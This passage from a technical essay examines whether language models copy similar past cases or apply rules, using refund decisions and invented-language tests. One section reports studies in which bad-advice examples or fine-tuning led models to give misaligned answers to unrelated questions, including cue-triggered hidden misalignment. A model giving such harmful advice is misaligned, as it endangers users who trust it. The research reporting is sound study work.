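| Half correct | 2 + 0 = 2, right | 2 + 0 = 2, right |
| All reversed | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong | 2 − 1 = 1, right |

Of random and reversed labels, only reversed labels can distinguish these two models. The language models that Min and colleagues studied mostly match the right-hand column. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J lost only about 10% of its score on classification and much less on multiple choice. Their result with random labels does count against simple copying, because a model that copied the nearest label would lose everything it had gained from the examples, and these models kept most of the gain.

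A tester can also use meaningless labels, so that only the examples show what each label means. Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Large models still did well, but small models lost much more accuracy. Instruction tuning, which is further training on written instructions, made models better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. When every label was reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, scored against the correct labels, fell to as low as 31% because it often followed the reversed labels. The instruction-tuned version never fell below chance.

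### What later experiments add

Smaller models do respond to reversed labels, though often only partly. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that reversal usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse on tasks they could otherwise do. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, reversing the labels lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the film reviews of SST-2 from 92.5% to 47.4%, which is about chance, so it must have changed nearly half of the model's answers.

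Krishna Kumar's "override rate" of zero does not support the conclusion that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of a label. The rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. Accuracy and the share of answers that follow the new labels are more useful measures. On news stories with four possible topics, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9% when the labels were altered, but only 20.8% of the answers matched the altered labels. More than a third matched neither, which suggests confusion more than copying.

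Changing labels may also change how many of each kind the prompt contains, which itself affects the answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small base models, which have had no instruction tuning, eight examples of simple tasks such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight examples had the same label, six models were right on at most 12% of the items whose correct answer was the other label. A single example with the other label, placed last, could undo the effect. In a version with four animals, accuracy on items whose correct answer was not the repeated label fell to zero, whereas with random labels two of the three models scored 46% and 73%. So if a tester gives every example the same new label, a change in the answer may have little to do with how similar the examples are to the test item. A good control puts the same labels on less similar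 examples.

Labels matter more when a model can't do the task without examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks where models without examples could only guess, such as working out an unknown arithmetic operation. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and the harm persisted when seven of the eight examples were correct. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of its wrong answers came from the operation in the single wrong example, which a majority vote over the examples would have ignored.

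In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez asked nine models to detect toxic messages, then added definitions or examples, or refined the prompts automatically. These changes corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and high-confidence errors were especially hard to correct.

The similarity of the examples to the query also matters. Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, but many working systems retrieve the cases closest to the query. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) retrieved similar examples for political texts, then swapped two labels in them. When they swapped "assassination" and "terrorism" in reports of violence in Pakistan, the score of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.806 to 0.430 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt still contained the correct definition of each. Across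 three datasets and two models, adding the definitions recovered at most 0.048 of the score lost to the swapped labels, and in one comparison it lowered the score further. On two of the datasets, a plain vote among the retrieved labels achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the examples.

### Refund decisions with a written policy and past cases

The shop's problem combines these conditions: a written policy, past cases similar to the new one, and some decisions that could go either way. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, varying labels and facts separately.

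One researcher paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and a travel insurer's cancellation terms, and wrote 310 requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without seeing past cases, and the 65 requests that it sometimes approved and sometimes denied became the test set. For each of these 65, the researcher wrote six near-copies by changing one to five details, so that the policy favoured approval for three and denial for the other three. The model then saw the policy, the request and one set of three near-copies, which were all labelled APPROVE, all labelled DENY or left unlabelled. It was instructed to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request.

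In one request, a customer wants a refund for a cooperative game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the advertised online mode. Steam guarantees refunds only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and reviews other requests individually. The three past cases involved the same complaint but weaker grounds for a refund, such as 120 hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when all three cases were marked DENY, and in all six when they were marked APPROVE. In those approvals, it cited the similar past cases as part of its reason.

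Over all 65 requests, with six tries each, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows.

| Labels on the three past cases | Facts favour approval | Facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raises approval by 38.5 points in the left column (from 5.6 to 44.1) and by 44.9 points in the right (from 28.7 to 73.6). The *label effect* is the mean of these two increases, 41.7 points, with a 95% interval from 31.3 to 52.0. It would be 100 points for a model that copied the nearest case and zero for one that only applied the policy. Most of the label effect comes from DENY labels, which lower approval by about 29 points on average compared with unlabelled cases, while APPROVE labels raise it by about 13.

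Two other models also showed the label effect. It was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests. On 34 requests under invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Why approvable cases lower approval

The middle row of the table, where the cases have no labels, is harder to explain. DeepSeek approved 33.1% of requests shown beside cases that deserved approval and 59.2% of those shown beside cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues call this difference the *facts contrast*. Calculated before rounding, it was −26.2 points for DeepSeek, with an interval from −40.0 to −12.8, and −21.0 for Luna. Copying, voting and kernel regression with a fixed similarity function all predict a contrast of zero without labels.

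DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests without past cases, but only 44.1% when given three near-copies that deserved approval and were correctly labelled APPROVE. A shop that added good examples of approved refunds to make its decisions more lenient could therefore make them stricter.

Most of the contrast comes from the approvable cases. Yao and colleagues found that unlabelled approvable cases lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned nothing. Unlabelled deniable cases raised it by 6.7 points, but that increase could be due to chance.

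The drop in approval is not just the model correcting for real weaknesses in a request. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and then agreed on an answer for each, which was a clear approval or denial for 39 of them. If the facts only corrected mistakes, they should lower approval mainly on requests the annotators would deny. The contrast was −24.6 points on requests they would approve and −23.3 on those they would deny. With so few requests, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 25 points either way, but the drop on requests the annotators would approve is clear.

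Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model infers from the approvable cases what the request lacks. A request with three hours of play may look worse beside three cases with less than two hours, even if the policy allows the reviewer to grant a refund anyway. This would be a reasonable use of past cases, though it sometimes gives too much weight to a missing detail. The other is a contrast bias, in which good cases raise the standard for everything judged after them. They cite a similar effect from Chen and colleagues (2024), where language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

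Approvable cases that rest on a rule irrelevant to the request would separate the two explanations. They don't show what the request is missing, so only a contrast bias predicts that including them would lower approval. The study has almost no such cases. In another run, DeepSeek itself decided three clear-cut requests earlier in the conversation. Approval of the next request was 9.4 points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval ran from −26.8 to 5.4, so this result is also inconclusive.

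### Near-copies and less similar cases

A label effect of 41.7 points could still come from the word APPROVE appearing three times, as in Liu's experiments with identical labels. To control for this, Yao and colleagues replaced the request's near-copies with those of another of the 65 requests under the same policy and kept the labels the same.

| Past cases shown to DeepSeek | Label effect | Facts contrast |
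|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | 42.7 points | −29.0 points |
| Near-copies of another request | 9.0 points | −22.3 points |

Three identical labels on less similar cases changed approval by only about a fifth as much, and the interval for that smaller effect reaches zero, so the repeated word explains little of the main result. The drop is more likely if the model weights each label by similarity than if it treats the labels as a sign that the company is generally lenient, because that inference should carry over to other requests under the same policy. But the substitute cases also relied on different rules, so similarity may not be the only reason for the drop.

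The facts contrast shrank to 77% of its original size, a change within the noise. Labels and facts therefore seem to work through different processes, and a retriever that finds less similar cases may weaken the effect of one while hardly changing the effect of the other. A team that tests only labelled cases cannot detect this, because the two effects partly cancel when the labels are correct.

### Thinking first, and requests that are not close calls

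Reasoning before answering reduces the label effect but does not remove it. On the invented policies, the effect was 37.5 points with DeepSeek's thinking mode on and 55.1 with it off. Thinking also made the model stricter, lowering its approval rate when it saw no past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%. This strictness, rather than closer attention to the policy, may explain some of the reduction in the label effect.

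The evidence is mixed for clearer requests. Yao and colleagues tested 72 requests outside the original selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The label effect was 4.0 points, just below their threshold for a positive result. But these requests had no near-copies of their own, so the past cases came from other requests. Such cases produced an effect of only 11.5 points on the close calls in the same run. We can therefore infer little from the small effect about how near-copies would change a clear decision.

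Luna's results suggest that labels could affect decisions even on requests that a model answers consistently without past cases. Without past cases, Luna gave the same decision six times out of six on 45 of the 65 requests. On those 45, near-copies still produced a label effect of 27.2 points. Six matching answers do not prove that a request is clear, because a request that Luna approves 90% of the time would get six approvals in a row about half the time. Still, a team that finds its model repeats its decisions cannot assume that the labels in its file are harmless.

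When the answer followed from one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a limit, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without examples, 93.8% with correctly labelled examples and 81.2% with reversed labels. The last two figures come from 24 requests, and the gap between them could be due to chance. DeepSeek did no worse with wrongly labelled examples than with none, which matches the work of Min and colleagues.

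### Re-checking the stored labels

If labels have this much influence, a wrong decision in the file can affect later requests, and an agent that stores its own decisions can spread the error further. Yao and colleagues tried to correct such errors by having a second model call decide each past case again from its facts. The new decision replaced the stored label before DeepSeek saw the case. They tested this with a quarter of the stored labels reversed at random.

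The repair missed its target, which was to cut the effect of label errors by at least 70%. The planned measure was how far decisions moved in the direction of any errors in the labels shown. This shift was 15.7 points when DeepSeek saw the stored labels and between 7.8 and 10.8 points with four versions of the re-check. That is a cut of 31% to 50%, with intervals that included no improvement. One reason for the shortfall is that the measure also counted mistakes the re-check introduced.

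A further, unplanned analysis measured only movement toward the reversed labels. It gives a better picture of the repair and includes a harder test in which the errors were in the cases the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| Stored labels, with an instruction to decide each case again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
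| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Labels from the re-check | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

The re-check removed most of the influence of the reversed labels, especially when the errors were in the cases that DeepSeek was most likely to see. Telling DeepSeek to decide the past cases again by itself did almost nothing in that situation. Deleting the labels takes less work and did about as well against random errors, but it also discards the correct labels and does not remove the effect of the facts. The re-check has a drawback when the file contains no reversed labels, because it changed 22% to 30% of decisions relative to a run with the stored labels, compared with 15% when Yao and colleagues repeated that run.

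### How far these results extend

The main experiment used requests for which DeepSeek did not clearly favor one answer, so the 41.7-point estimate applies to close decisions, not to all the requests a company receives. Only three models were tested. Haiku was not tested for the facts contrast, and the comparison with another request's cases used only DeepSeek.

The materials were also cleaner than a real file. One person wrote the public-policy requests and their near-copies, although the human annotators agreed with that person's label on all 20 of the past cases they checked. In the main experiment, the three labels always agreed, whereas a real search may return mixed labels, such as two refunds and a replacement. In the experiment with a searchable store, 96 of the 102 cases retrieved for the close calls were near-copies of the request. A shop whose closest past complaint is only loosely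 related to the new one can expect a smaller label effect, but would have to run the test on its own file to find out how much smaller.

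## Making copying and rule-following give different answers

Editing the labels shows whether they affect a model's decision, but not how. If the model's answer changes, it could have copied the nearest label or worked out a new rule from all of them.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish copying from rule-following, because they give the same answer on most ordinary complaints. For example, under the shop's thirty-day rule, both give a refund for a complaint from day 12 whose closest case is a refund from day 10.

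The third test therefore uses queries for which the closest case suggests one answer and the rule requires another.

1. State the rule in the prompt, or include enough cases to imply it.
2. Write a query that matches one case in everything except the feature the rule depends on, such as a complaint from day 31 that otherwise repeats a refunded one.
3. Record the probability of each of the two answers. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, ask several times and count.
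4. Write equally many queries in which the two answers change places, so that a general leaning towards refunds cancels out.
5. Remove the close case and ask again. If the model still gets the answer wrong, it probably can't apply the rule at all, and its first mistake is weak evidence of copying.

### A language invented for each prompt

A model may already know a shop's rule from its training text. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing a new small language for every prompt. Their example has seven solved lines and one left to solve.

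| Request | Made-up word | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| small | dap | dap-il |
| big | trum | trum-or |
| one | fen | fen-um |
| many | pab | pab-nak |
| small one | gib | gib-il-um |
| small many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big many | wug | ? |

"Big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak, so the rule gives wug-or-nak. The closest example, by Yang and colleagues' definition, is "big one zud", and reusing its endings on the new word gives wug-or-um. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to these two answers:

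P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(rule answer)].

If a model gives wug-or-um a probability of 0.06 and wug-or-nak a probability of 0.02, P(copy) is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.92, which belongs to all other continuations.

Of the 17 models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the grouping, since Pythia-12B copies while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combines the endings correctly. The table lists five of the models and what each wrote when it had to produce the word itself.

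| Model | P(copy) | Wrote the rule answer | Wrote the copied answer | Stopped after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Pythia-410M had the highest P(copy) of all 17 models but wrote the copied answer on only 13% of prompts. P(copy) is therefore not the share of prompts on which a model copies, and a tester should report both figures.

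The choice of closest example is also partly a convention. "Small many vok" shares one word with the request, just as "big one zud" does, and copying its endings would give wug-il-nak. Yang and colleagues call the example that shares the first word the closest. In a version built from real Southern Quechua nouns, models did not consistently favour copying the closest example over copying the other one. They seemed to favour combinations they had already seen. The accuracy measure accounts for this, because it requires the rule answer to outscore all three other combinations of endings.

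### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

To find out what the answer depends on, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, at the point where it answers. With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B made the copied answer about 8 times as probable as the rule answer, averaging on a log scale. When they blocked the closest example's second ending, the rule answer became about 13 times as probable as the copied one. With the full prompt, Qwen3-8B made the rule answer several thousand times as probable as the copied one. When they blocked the requested word ("many" in the illustration), the copied answer became about 4.5 times as probable as the rule answer.

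Deleting lines from the prompt is an alternative when a model's probabilities are available but its attention is not. Deleting the closest example made Pythia-2.8B favour the rule answer, while deleting two unrelated lines changed almost nothing.

The request still affects the output of models that copy. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the requested word with the state from a prompt where the request was for the other value. The Pythia models they tested then wrote the newly requested combination 59% to 69% of the time if it was already in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it wasn't. Qwen3-8B wrote combinations that weren't in the prompt 91% of the time. So a high P(copy) may mean that a model can't build the right answer and repeats one from the prompt instead. A model that could apply the shop's policy but follows old decisions has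 a different problem, which probably needs a different remedy.

A low P(copy) rules out copying the whole answer of the most similar case, but it doesn't rule out lookup. A model could still look up -or under "big" and -nak under "many" and join them, which is copying from two cases, each chosen by a single feature. For the shop, ruling out whole-answer copying is usually what matters, because a model that looks up the right clause of the policy and applies it will get the day-31 complaint right.

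### When control passes to the request

Yang and colleagues ran the task on the released checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| What changed | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Single endings mostly right, for both features | by 338 billion |
| Blocking the requested word matters more than blocking the closest ending | between 336 and 630 billion |
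| Rule answer ranks first more often than chance (25%) | about 1.5 trillion |
| Model writes the rule answer unaided on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion. Either way, for roughly a trillion tokens, the request already influenced the answer more than the closest example did. The model still did no better than guessing during that period, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

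The order in the table doesn't hold in every case. It is clear in OLMo-3-7B and in Comma, a model from another group, but an older OLMo model went back and forth, and its accuracy rose before the request took lasting control. When short codes replaced the word endings, OLMo-2-7B reached all the later stages much sooner, and the change in control and the rise in accuracy came at about the same time. The dates therefore apply to this task and don't show when OLMo-2-7B learned to follow rules in general.

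The Pythia models may copy partly because their training stopped at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2-7B began to change. More training isn't enough by itself, though, since OLMoE-1B-7B was still copying after 5 trillion tokens.

Spelling can change whether a model appears to follow the rule. In the Quechua version, Qwen3-8B ranked the rule answer first on at least 83% of prompts when each ending was a separate token, but on 42% in standard spelling, where tokens often cross the boundary between the noun and its ending. A team testing its own system should use the format in which the system will receive its cases.

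### Further training that did and did not help

Yang and colleagues then continued the training of two small models that copy, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM2-360M, on different kinds of text.

| Further training | Model | P(copy) afterwards | Wrote the rule answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | about 0.84 | 1% |
| Real passages that define a term and later use it | 1.7B | about 0.84 | 1% |
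| Ordinary text with 3% invented documents that define endings and ask for combinations | 1.7B | 0.006 | 99% |
| Ordinary text with a penalty on attention to the closest ending | 360M | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0% |

Most of the effect of the invented documents came within the first 50 million tokens. A variant for the smaller model worked about as well, even though every requested combination already appeared on another word in the same document, so copying would always have been enough. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on prompts of this kind, the model first relied more heavily on the closest example and only later began to produce combinations it hadn't seen.

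The penalty in the last row targeted ten *copy-favouring heads*, the attention heads whose output added most to the score of the copied answer. It cut their attention to the closest ending from about a third to under 1%, but the model never wrote the rule answer. Switching off five such heads in other models weakened the preference for the copied answer in several of them, but in no model did this account for most of the effect of blocking the closest ending. Disrupting Pythia's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, did little to help it write unseen combinations. Removing a model's means of copying apparently leaves it without an answer unless it has learned another way to produce one.

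Another kind of training had the opposite results. A language model rewrote real documents as short exercises, each defining a label or term and asking a question that could only be answered using the definition. After fine-tuning on these, SmolLM2-1.7B was 17.6 points more accurate at sorting questions into types with made-up names and 17.2 points more accurate on encyclopedia entries, although neither dataset was in the exercises. Its results on the made-up words did not change. Training on the invented documents did not generally improve results on other tests of combining known parts, and OLMo-2-7B got worse at one of them after similar training. A shop that fine-tunes a model to apply its policy should therefore expect improvement mainly on the kind of question the model practises, and would have to test separately how it handles the day-31 complaint.

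### Learning from context and from weights

In an earlier experiment, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's tendency to copy or follow rules depends on where it stores its cases. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, they used what psychologists call a partial-exposure test. In the shop example, suppose the file holds three kinds of complaint.

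| Complaint | Decision |
|---|---|
| Late, toaster | replacement |
| Late, kettle | replacement |
| On time, kettle | refund |
| On time, toaster | ? |

The simplest rule that fits the file depends only on timing and gives a refund. Overall resemblance gives no clear answer, because the new complaint shares the toaster with replacement cases and the timing with refund cases. Over many such queries, a model that generalises from exemplars should therefore split its answers evenly, while a rule-following model should always choose the refund. A guessing model would also split evenly, so Chan and colleagues included cases with a third label that matched neither feature, which a guessing model would choose about as often as the others.

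The first experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on lists of numbers instead of words. When the transformers had learned the three combinations in training, and so stored them in their weights, they always followed the rule. When the same combinations came in the prompt, their answers split almost evenly between the two labels. These transformers had learned to use examples in a prompt by training on tasks that either copying or rule-following could solve. After training on tasks that only rule-following could solve, they also followed the rule when the combinations came in the prompt.

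Language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model descriptions that each combined a colour and a shape, with nonsense words as labels. The model favoured colour even in a control condition where neither feature was more informative, so they measured the change from that control. Whichever feature the rule used, the model relied on that feature more often than in the control. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and almost absent at 1 billion.

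This agrees only partly with the made-up-word results. Both studies found language models that use more than resemblance, and in both, training made a transformer more rule-based. But the trend with size came from one family of models, and Yang and colleagues found that size is a poor predictor across families. Neither study removes the need to test a given system.

The finding that information in the weights leads to rules is also less secure for language models. Chan and colleagues did not test it in language models, since they would have had to control a large model's training data. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) fitted a rule-based model and an analogy-based model to GPT-J's training data, then compared their predictions for made-up adjectives with GPT-J's. It concluded that GPT-J generalises by analogy. It also found that every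 occurrence of a word influences GPT-J's predictions, whereas people count each distinct word once. If the same holds for a policy trained on a company's records, a decision that appears a hundred times will influence the policy far more than the variety of those cases justifies.

### Unrelated questions

The queries so far have been similar to the examples. To test how broadly the examples influence a model, a tester can show it several cases of some recognisable conduct on one narrow subject and then ask about something else. For example, the shop could show the model eight complaints with the clerk's rude replies, then ask it to draft a birthday greeting for a colleague.

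One simple measure is the share of sampled answers on a new subject that show the trait, which *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses for fine-tuned models. For a prompted model, the tester would compare this share with the share when the prompt has no examples and the share when it has polite examples in the same format.

If the label is the text of the recorded reply, a strict nearest-neighbour rule returns a rude reply about a kettle. If the label is the rudeness, the rule predicts a rude greeting every time, because all eight labels are the same and their weighted average doesn't depend on the weights. To predict anything in between, one has to assume that well-behaved cases from training are weighed against the eight in the prompt. Rudeness should then be common in replies to complaints and become rarer as the questions become less similar to complaints.

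In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples on a narrow subject in a model's context can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Others had already seen this after fine-tuning and named it *emergent misalignment*. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's team attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the misbehavior worse.

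In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues put eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, before 64 questions on other topics. Another model judged the answers, and human raters who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgments. When the advice appeared as solved examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of the questions after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. For instance, when asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, it recommended cutting off social support to force oneself to adapt.

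Of the 64 questions, 29 concerned money, danger, health or crime. The rate after financial advice was 28.6% on the other 35, which implies an average of about 33% on those 29. The gap should have been much wider if similarity of subject decided how far the conduct spread, although this division of the questions is a coarse measure of similarity.

In a second comparison, which is harder to reconcile with lookup by content, Liu and colleagues kept the text of the financial advice the same and changed only how they presented it.

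| Presentation of the same bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Solved examples | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as bad examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0% |

These figures come from a single set of eight examples. Across ten sets, the gap between solved examples and documents was 30 points. A similarity function that compares only the subject of the advice with the subject of the question gives the same score in every row, so it can't predict the differences. Adding format to the comparison doesn't explain the last row, because those documents look no more like the question than the ones in the second row. The model seems to treat the eight items as a sample of how it should answer, which is closer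 to inferring a task than to finding a similar case. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the last two rows, which is that the model gave bad advice because it obeyed a request to imitate bad advice. When the documents held sound advice, the same request produced no misaligned answers.

The effect depends on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. A system message marking the past cases in the prompt as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero, even when the user's message asked the model to continue in the style of those cases. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around such a message.

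After fine-tuning, bad behaviour seems to spread more by similarity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 varied questions. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each question was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, since they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. With the advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer, but this was not true for insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar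 pattern in a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which the paper treats as closest to the training data, but they also appeared on questions about everyday relationships.

Here similarity matters for what is in the weights and hardly at all for what is in the prompt, which is nearly the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found. The comparison is loose, because they studied categories with two features and this result concerns a manner of answering. Li and colleagues tested prompts directly, and after eight harmful examples they found no tendency for harm to fall with distance. But those examples answered broad questions rather than questions on one subject, and the researchers apparently still measured distance from the fine-tuning data, so they could have missed the model relying on whichever of the eight examples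 was most similar. A better test would use examples on a single subject and measure each question's distance from them.

Ordinary unrelated questions can also miss behavior that a cue would trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on a mixture of bad security advice and harmless conversations. The model looked well behaved on the standard questions, but it gave some misaligned answers when the same questions ended with a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which resembles the setting of the security advice. These answers became more frequent as the share of bad advice in the training data rose. The shop should therefore ask for the birthday greeting twice, once plainly and once with a phrase common in its complaints, such as an order number or a mention of the warranty.

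## Testing whether choices follow payoffs, frequency or stated beliefs

The tests so far used cases that record a decision but not its outcome. Many systems, such as an agent that logs its actions and their results, also have access to outcomes. Such a system could weigh past payoffs, as case-based decision theory does, or use them to form beliefs about what each act will lead to. It could also ignore payoffs and repeat the most frequent act.

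These possibilities are rarely distinguishable in an ordinary log. People repeat what has worked in similar situations, so the action with the highest payoff tends to be both the most frequent one and the one taken in the most similar past case. For the fourth test, the tester writes the logs instead of using ordinary ones.

1. Write files in which the frequency of each act, its payoff and the similarity of its past situations vary independently. Rotate the names of the acts and the order of the cases.
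2. Show the model a file and a new complaint, and record its choice.
3. In a separate conversation, show it the same material and ask how probable it is that each act will satisfy the customer.
4. Work out what four predictors would choose: the most frequent act, the act in the nearest case, the act with the highest similarity-weighted payoff, and the act with the highest expected value under the stated probabilities.
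5. Count matches where the predictors disagree. Do this once with the model answering immediately and once with it reasoning first.

Step 3 needs a separate conversation because a model that has just written "80%" may pick an act to match.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) supports rotating the names and running the test twice, once without reasoning and once with it. The paper followed reasoning agents as they chose between up, down, left and right. Before any reasoning, the action that an agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.66 for decisions that ended in "right" and 0.14 for "up" and "down". The agents could be biased towards the word "right", or "right" may often have been the obvious move, and rotating the names would separate the two explanations. The leading action changed six times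 on average before the agent settled, so a test without reasoning may not reliably predict what the same model does after reasoning.

### A file on which the four predictors disagree

Suppose the shop's file holds ten cases, each marked 1 if the customer was satisfied and 0 if not. A new customer writes that her kettle has failed and she needs a working one by Friday.

| Act | Cases | Similarity of each | Satisfied | Similarity-weighted payoff | Stated probability of satisfaction |
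|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Repair | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refund | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Replacement | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The voucher is the most frequent action, and the most similar case used a repair. A refund has the highest similarity-weighted payoff, whether the tester sums or averages the payoffs. A replacement has the highest expected value, which equals the stated probability of satisfying the customer because a satisfied customer counts as 1.

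One choice on one file proves little. Over many files, the tester can fit a weight for each predictor:

P(a) ∝ exp(w₁·F(a) + w₂·N(a) + w₃·U(a) + w₄·E(a)).

F(a) is the share of cases with act a, N(a) is 1 if the nearest case has that act and 0 otherwise, U(a) is the act's similarity-weighted payoff, and E(a) is the act's expected value. The tester puts all four predictors on a common scale, fits their weights on half of the files and predicts the choices in the other half. If dropping a predictor makes those predictions no worse, the tester has no reason from these data to keep it.

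### Weighing cases and theories together

A system may well use both past payoffs and beliefs. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, give a model of such an agent. A theory, in their sense, is anything that gives a probability for each outcome of an act. In a simple version, the agent's support for the outcome r of some act is

W(r) = λ·S(r) + Σ ν(t)·P_t(r),

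where S(r) is the total similarity of the past cases in which that act led to r, ν(t) is the agent's belief in theory t, and P_t(r) is the probability that t gives to r. The factor λ sets how much cases count relative to theories. (Gilboa and colleagues build it into the similarity numbers, and they also let a hundredth matching case add less than the first.) The act's score is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its support. With λ at zero, the agent maximises expected utility. If the theories carry no weight, it follows case-based decision theory.

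In the shop example, the tester can replace the theories with the stated probabilities. A refund then scores 0.8λ + 0.5 and a replacement 0.3λ + 0.8, so the agent switches from replacement to refund when λ passes 0.6. Neither a voucher nor a repair scores highest at any value of λ, so choosing one would suggest that the agent is repeating the most common action or copying the nearest case.

The balance between relying on theories and relying on similar past cases also shifts with experience. Gilboa and colleagues describe a market analyst who had to predict share prices just before the New York exchange reopened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under his usual theories, such an event had almost no probability, so he based his forecast of a seven percent fall on what had happened after Pearl Harbor and similar attacks.

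In the model, the agent multiplies its belief in each theory by the probability that theory assigned to the observed outcome. Suppose one theory, with weight 0.6, holds that refunds satisfy 90% of customers, and another, with weight 0.4, holds that they satisfy 50%. If a refunded customer is dissatisfied, the weights fall to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Their sum falls from 1 to 0.26, so cases now count almost four times as much relative to theories. The formal rule rescales the theories' weights to sum to one, so the weight on cases has to rise to produce the same shift. A tester can check for this shift by adding a surprising outcome to the file and fitting λ again.

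A low λ does not show that the model ignored the file because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, an agent's theories may already include everything it can learn from its past cases. It helps to ask for the probabilities with and without the file and measure the difference.

### A program fitted to human choices

Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, give an example of a full fit, using data from experiments in which people learned to sort eight objects into two categories, with feedback after each guess. The objects differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size, and there were six sorting schemes of varying difficulty. Each experiment produced 150 error rates, one for each scheme in each of 25 blocks of trials.

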